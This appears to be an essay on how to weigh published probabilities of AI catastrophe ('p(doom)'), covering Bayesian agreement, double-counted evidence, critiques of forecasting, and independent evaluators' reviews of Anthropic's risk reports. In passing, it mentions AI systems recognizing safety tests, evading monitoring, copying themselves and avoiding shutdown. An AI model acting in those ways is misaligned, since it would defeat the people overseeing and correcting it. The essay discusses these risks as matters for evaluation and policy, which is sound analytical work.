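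Suppose two engineers both start with a 10% probability that a new kind of AI system is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 9. They test it separately, and each gets an impression that is three times as likely if the system is dangerous as if it is safe. Each privately moves to odds of 3 to 9, or 25%. When one of them shares her estimate, the other can infer that she must have seen something alarming, and he triples his own odds again. She does the same with his estimate, and both end at 9 to 9, or 50%, without either having described what they saw.

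So Aumann's theorem leaves room for tacit grounds. But the engineers succeed because each knows the other's starting probability. A stranger who says 25% may have started at 10% and seen something that tripled the odds of danger, or started at 50% and seen something that cut the odds to a third. A listener can't tell from the number alone whether the stranger's evidence was alarming or reassuring.

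Most of the other conditions fail for p(doom) as well. Aumann assumed that people know what evidence others might have received and how they would have responded to it. Listeners don't know this about Hinton or Yudkowsky, and they can't rule out that a forecaster has counted one impression five times. Often they don't know whether two forecasters mean the same event.

People can also agree on an estimate without having combined their evidence. If two coins are tossed and two people each see a different one, each will give a 50% probability that the coins match. Hearing the other's estimate changes nothing, although together they know the answer. Similarly, one engineer may know that an AI system can recognize a safety test, and another may know that the company will release anything that passes the test. Both could honestly give low estimates until they shared what they knew.

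### Five forecasters and one essay

A listener who can't see anyone's reasons may try to compensate by counting how many people agree. Suppose she gives AI catastrophe a 5% probability, then hears from five forecasters who each have evidence that multiplies the odds by 2.4. How far she should raise her probability depends on where they got their evidence.

| Where the five got their evidence | Combined factor | Listener's new probability |
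|---|---|---|
| Five separate sources | 80 | 81% |
| One essay they all read (a factor of 2), plus each one's own work (1.2) | 5 | 21% |
| One essay they all read, and nothing else | 2.4 | 11% |

If the forecasters write out their reasons, the listener can see that the same essay appears five times and count it once. A forecaster who says only that the situation looks bad may not know how much of that impression came from the essay. The listener then can't tell which row applies, and her answer could be anywhere from 11% to 81%.

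### The demand for published reasons

Some critics want governments to disregard such estimates altogether. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) compare the estimates with odds on a horse race. They argue that a tipster doesn't owe anyone reasons, because people are free to ignore the odds, but a government that restricts what people do has to explain itself. If it acts on a forecast, the forecaster has to supply the explanation.

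Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think a forecaster can try to convince a skeptic by counting similar past cases, by calculating from a reliable theory, or by appealing to her own judgment. Scientists can combine counting and calculation for asteroids, because thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls as size increases. For AI, they argue, a forecaster has only her judgment to rely on, and a skeptic will want to see how accurate it has been in the past.

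Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any track record could validate estimates of very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they forecast, but one never goes below 1%, so she exaggerates every rarer risk. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score better, we would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. So even a superb record can't show whether a forecaster's 1% should have been one in a million. The argument is weaker against larger numbers. By the same formula, it would take roughly ten thousand forecasts under the first rule to detect a forecaster who never went below 10%, and a professional weather forecaster could make that many over a career. Yudkowsky's 95% is a different kind of claim, since he can't have reached it by rounding up a tiny risk.

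In a 2023 podcast interview, the economist Tyler Cowen said he had asked well-informed people for a mathematical model of how AI would end the world, and that as far as he could tell, twenty years of debate hadn't produced one. Researchers have many models of epidemics and climate change. Cowen argued that people can examine those models and test them against data, even if they don't like them.

Carlsmith's six premises and the AI Futures Project's calculations partly meet this demand by giving critics specific claims to dispute. But people trust a climate model when it matches measured temperatures, and nobody can take a comparable measurement for the last steps of an AI catastrophe. Publishing a model whose inputs are gut estimates lets readers follow its reasoning but doesn't confirm its results.

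One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that uncertainty about the risk also weakens their own argument. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger, but it is hard to see how they know that if nobody can estimate the danger. They also want governments to choose policies that fit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader asked why the policies shouldn't also have to do good if the risk is high, which seems a fair question.

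### Saying how much is ignorance

A bare percentage can mislead even when the speaker is candid. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say this bewildered experts.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) proposes reporting two numbers, belief and plausibility, instead of a single probability. Belief, in Lohn's technical sense, is the strength of the evidence for an outcome. Plausibility is what remains after you subtract the strength of the evidence against it from 1. If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, your belief in rolling a star is 1/6. The plausibility is 4/6, because all three unseen sides might also have stars. If someone insisted on a single probability,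 you might say 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen.

An expert on AI could likewise divide 100% among certainty that there will be a catastrophe, certainty that there won't, and ignorance. The table shows two experts who would both publish a p(doom) of 25%.

| Certain of catastrophe | Certain of no catastrophe | Ignorance | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
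| 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 0.1% | 99.7% |

This would suit Hinton, who has repeatedly said that he is guessing but still sees his guess reported in headlines. It also makes ignorance harder to pass off as knowledge. But a forecaster can give three numbers without explaining any of them, and an official who hears "0.1% and 99.7%" still has to decide what to do.

Ngo (2023) drew a different lesson from his debate with Yudkowsky in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*. Some people report the probability their model of the world implies, while others first adjust for "Knightian uncertainty", meaning possible gaps in the model that they can't account for directly. When someone in the first group says 90%, a listener in the second takes this as a claim to predict the future impossibly well. They then argue about whether anyone can predict that well instead of discussing AI. Ngo says this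 kept happening with Yudkowsky.

He advises describing the model, for instance by saying "I see vanishingly few plausible paths by which we survive". One listener might turn that into a 10% chance of catastrophe and another into 90%, but both can ask about the paths. This helps only if the speaker can say something about them.

Commenters pointed out that allowing for gaps needn't make a forecast less gloomy. Suppose a forecaster's model implies 90%, and she thinks there is an even chance that the model is badly wrong. If she would say 5% without the model, her overall figure is 47.5%, and if she would say 60%, it is 75%. One commenter was more pessimistic because he couldn't predict AI, since people will struggle to control what they can't predict. Another noted that someone who dismisses forecasts because the future feels unpredictable is also trusting a gut feeling.

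### Is there a right number to find?

Some critics go further and argue that an unprecedented catastrophe has no canonical probability, meaning one on which all reasonable ways of interpreting the evidence would converge. A lack of precedent alone doesn't rule out such a probability. If astronomers saw an asteroid heading for a planet that had never been hit, they would agree about how orbits work, and each new observation would bring their estimates of the chance of impact closer together.

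With AI, people disagree about the mechanism, and another year without catastrophe fits the optimistic theories about as well as the pessimistic ones. Some discoveries could even widen the disagreement. If a new system finds thousands of software flaws, a pessimist may see a weapon where an optimist sees a way to repair the software.

Defenders of p(doom) reply that there is plenty of relevant evidence about algorithms, companies and governments, and that an ideal reasoner could learn a great deal from it. The critics answer that more data doesn't help decide between rival theories unless the theories predict different data. That is correct, but people have to check case by case whether the predictions differ, and can't assume in advance that they don't. If the critics are right, their conclusion also applies to low estimates, because an estimate of 1% would depend as much on its holder's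 assumptions as an estimate of 90% does.

As a remedy, the critics propose that both sides name an observable event in advance and agree on whether it should raise or lower their estimates.

### An adversarial collaboration

The Forecasting Research Institute has looked for events like that. In its 2022 tournament, few people changed their minds, although the organizers paid them for persuading others. In 2023 it tried an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 specialists who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters. Each spent between 25 and 100 hours on the project over eight weeks.

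| Group | Median probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptics | 0.1% | 0.12% |

They started out differing by a factor of 250, which Lohn uses to show how little experts agree, and finished differing by a factor of about 170. Even this small change may be partly noise, because one or two people can shift the median in a group of 11.

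The participants also looked for questions that would have answers by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the gap of twenty percentage points by about one point.

Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the Institute traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI. Timing also explained some of the gap. When asked whether AI would, within a thousand years, cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, the skeptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group gave 40%.

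The participants still disagreed after weeks of exchanging the reasons they could state, so something besides those reasons was probably keeping them apart. A defender of tacit grounds could take some encouragement from this, since it may have been trained judgment. But it may only have been different starting probabilities, and in either case it supported the skeptics' 0.12% as much as the concerned group's 20%.

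### Grounds that a reviewer can read

Some grounds are missing from public debate only because their holders keep them confidential. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic has instead begun giving a team from METR, the nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's.

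METR had already started a more limited review of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which sets out its reasoning in unusual detail. The report divides the case that Anthropic's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe into numbered claims. One is that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely". Four narrower claims support it, including one about experience with earlier models and another about how the company trained the current ones. In two of the four, the company claims only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". Even in a report this detailed, somebody had to judge how unlikely the misalignment is.

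Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. Examples that readers of the public version could not see made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

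The reviewers call their review "relatively lightweight", and it relied solely on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic cut nothing from the review, but could have redacted any part of it or vetoed it. A veto matters even if the company never uses it, because readers can't know whether an unfavorable review would have appeared. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic had shared drafts with and without redactions. Seeing both lets a reviewer judge whether the cuts hide anything important.

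The deeper access led to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR was free to tell readers so. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public report had said that AI wasn't yet doubling the pace of research. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version said that it plausibly was.

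A reviewer can therefore confirm that hidden evidence exists and check whether the public summary matches it. But METR says much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations. Where the evidence is ambiguous, the verdict depends on the reviewers' judgment, so readers have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. For this reason, Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust evaluators' honesty, but not their judgment on hard scientific questions. Outsiders could also tell which evaluators are competent, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones.

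None of this works for an impression that nobody can write down. METR could read every document at Anthropic without finding an engineer's sense that a system has become evasive, so it could only test her. Suppose METR tosses a coin for each of twenty systems and secretly trains the system to be evasive if the coin lands heads. If she classifies 17 or more correctly, luck is a poor explanation, because someone guessing would do that well only about once in 800 tries. Others could then use her ratings of similar systems without understanding how she reaches them, as a doctor can use a pathologist's Bayes factor.

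### Private belief and public decisions

Governments have good reasons to ask for more justification for an estimate than a private person needs. They owe an explanation to the people their policies restrict, and they have to guard against dishonesty. If officials acted on unexplained numbers, people with a cause would have an incentive to exaggerate their estimates, and nobody could catch them.

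Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. But a government that leaves AI companies alone is also relying on an estimate. Suppose a safety rule would remove a tenth of whatever risk there is that AI kills all eight billion people, and officials consider its drawbacks as bad as losing a million lives. The rule is worth having if the risk is above 0.125%. An official who accepts these figures but rejects the rule is assuming that the risk is lower, and has no better track record to cite than Hinton has.

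How much explanation officials should require depends on what they plan to do. If several experienced engineers say they are alarmed but can't explain why, a government has reason to pay for an investigation, which costs little and might turn up grounds that others can check. The government would need far more explanation to justify banning a technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to companies and other private decision makers using these forecasts. That seems right for most companies, but an executive who releases a powerful AI system because it feels safe to him risks other people's lives, much as a regulator would. If governments owe reasons because others bear the consequences, he owes them too. An engineer who quits her job over a similar feeling doesn't owe anyone an explanation.
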